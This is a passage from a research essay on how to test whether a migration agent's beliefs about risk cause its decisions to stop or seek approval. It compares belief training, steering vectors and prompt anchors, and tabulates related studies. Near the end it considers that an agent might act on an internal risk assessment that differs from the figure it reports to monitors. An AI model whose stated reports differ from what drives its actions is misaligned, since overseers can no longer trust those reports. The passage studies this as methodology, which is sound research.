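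Some results suggest the effect is fairly specific to beliefs about capability. Other pairs of positive and negative beliefs, such as being lovable or unlovable, changed the use of "I don't know" much less in Llama and Qwen, by at most 3.2 points. But in Gemma they changed it by 6 to 7 points, compared with 11.9 for beliefs about capability. Several other measures, including trust and giving up on hard problems, changed with any negative belief. Across the 17 measures of behaviour, Wu and colleagues report only two predictions that held in every set of trained models. One was the effect of capability beliefs on the use of "I don't know", and the other was that models trained to feel worthless stated their own needs less often.

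Wu and colleagues also put the belief in the prompt instead of training it into the model. The effects appeared again in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, so they don't depend on retraining. But a description of an incapable person may work as an instruction to act like one. Telling the migration agent to believe that the risk is high has the same problem.

To apply the method to risk, a researcher could train one copy of the migration agent on remarks by an engineer who expects migrations to fail and another on remarks by an engineer who expects them to succeed. The remarks shouldn't mention stopping, asking for approval or how bad a failure would be. A third copy, trained on remarks by someone who is gloomy about an unrelated subject, would show how much of the effect comes from general pessimism. The researcher would need several copies of each kind, because all runs of one copy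 share the quirks of its training. Wu and colleagues' behavioural results come from three models, one of which they trained three times.

### Which results concern risk of harm

None of these experiments changed a model's belief about the probability of harm and then measured whether it went ahead with a dangerous action.

| Study | Intervention | State it aimed to change | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
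| Okcu and colleagues | Reasoning text | Preferred move in a grid | Next move | An added passage changed 62.5% to 100% of moves |
| Okcu and colleagues | Activations | Preferred move in a grid | Next move | No better than a random direction |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Activations | Confidence in an answer | Answer or abstain | Abstention ranged from 7.0% to 66.5% |
| Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues | Activations | Belief in one of two answers | Which answer to give | Scores moved as intended in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases |
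| Walsh and Barkett | Activations | Whether a gain or loss was settled | Bet and level of risk | Median change of zero |
| Wu and colleagues | Training | Belief in own ability | Answer or say "I don't know" | "I don't know" rose by 6.8 to 15.8 points |

The work on confidence is the most relevant to the migration agent. Confidence in an answer is one minus the probability that it is wrong, so abstaining when confidence is low resembles asking for approval when risk is high. Kumaran and colleagues' result makes it plausible that models have internal estimates of this kind and act on them.

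The two cases still differ in ways that could matter. A wrong answer to a quiz question harms nobody, so the result doesn't show how a model weighs the size of a loss. Confidence also concerns what the model knows, while the risk of data loss depends on servers and backups. Finally, Gemma answered immediately, but an agent may reason through thousands of words of logs before it acts. Kumaran and colleagues say it is not yet known whether steering works when a model's uncertainty is spread across a long chain of reasoning.

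Walsh and Barkett measured risk-taking, but the state they steered represented a fact about the past. Even if steering it had changed Gemma's bets, it might have done so by changing Gemma's appetite for risk rather than its estimate of the chance of losing.

### Comparing these results with anchors

To compare an anchor with an internal intervention, the researcher should use their Wald estimates rather than their raw effects. A strong vector will change more decisions than a weak anchor, even if the belief has the same effect on them in both cases.

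Similar slopes from an anchor and from steering, such as 0.75 and 0.8, are more persuasive than similar slopes from two pairs of anchors. An anchor is most likely to violate exclusion by acting as a hint, and a steering vector by containing a tendency to stop, so it would be a coincidence if these errors were the same size. But the two methods can share some errors. Both could make the agent expect a worse loss, and if the agent always states double its internal assessment of the risk, both slopes will be half their true size.

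If the anchor changes decisions and steering doesn't, the researcher should first check whether steering changed the stated risk. If it didn't, as may have happened in Gemma's bets, the experiment doesn't test the belief's effect on decisions. If steering did change it, the two main explanations are that the anchor worked as a hint, or that the vector changed what the agent reports without changing the assessment it acts on. Overwriting the number wouldn't show which is true, but a placebo anchor or a ticket that states the exact risk could help.

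Conversely, steering could change decisions while an anchor raises the stated risk without changing them. The anchor may have changed only the number the agent wrote, as anchors do in people according to scale distortion theory. Or the steering vector may be pushing the agent to stop directly, rather than by changing its belief about the risk. Building the vector from a task that involves no choice would make this second explanation less likely.

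A researcher with access to the activations can also measure how the anchor changes them. If the 60% anchor raises the stated risk by 12 points, it should also move the activations along the direction that represents risk, about as far as steering that produces the same increase. A much smaller movement would suggest that the anchor mostly affects the stated number. It could also mean that the direction captures only part of the agent's assessment, which Sobotka and colleagues thought possible for their own probe.

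Disagreement about the stated number is easier to interpret. If overwriting 25% with 5% doesn't change the decision but steering does, the agent probably acts on its internal assessment and ignores the figure it wrote. Its reports could still be useful to someone monitoring it, but correcting them wouldn't make it safer. If overwriting changes the decision but steering doesn't, correcting the figure would change what the agent does, but the role of its internal assessment would remain unknown until someone found a steering vector that changed that assessment.
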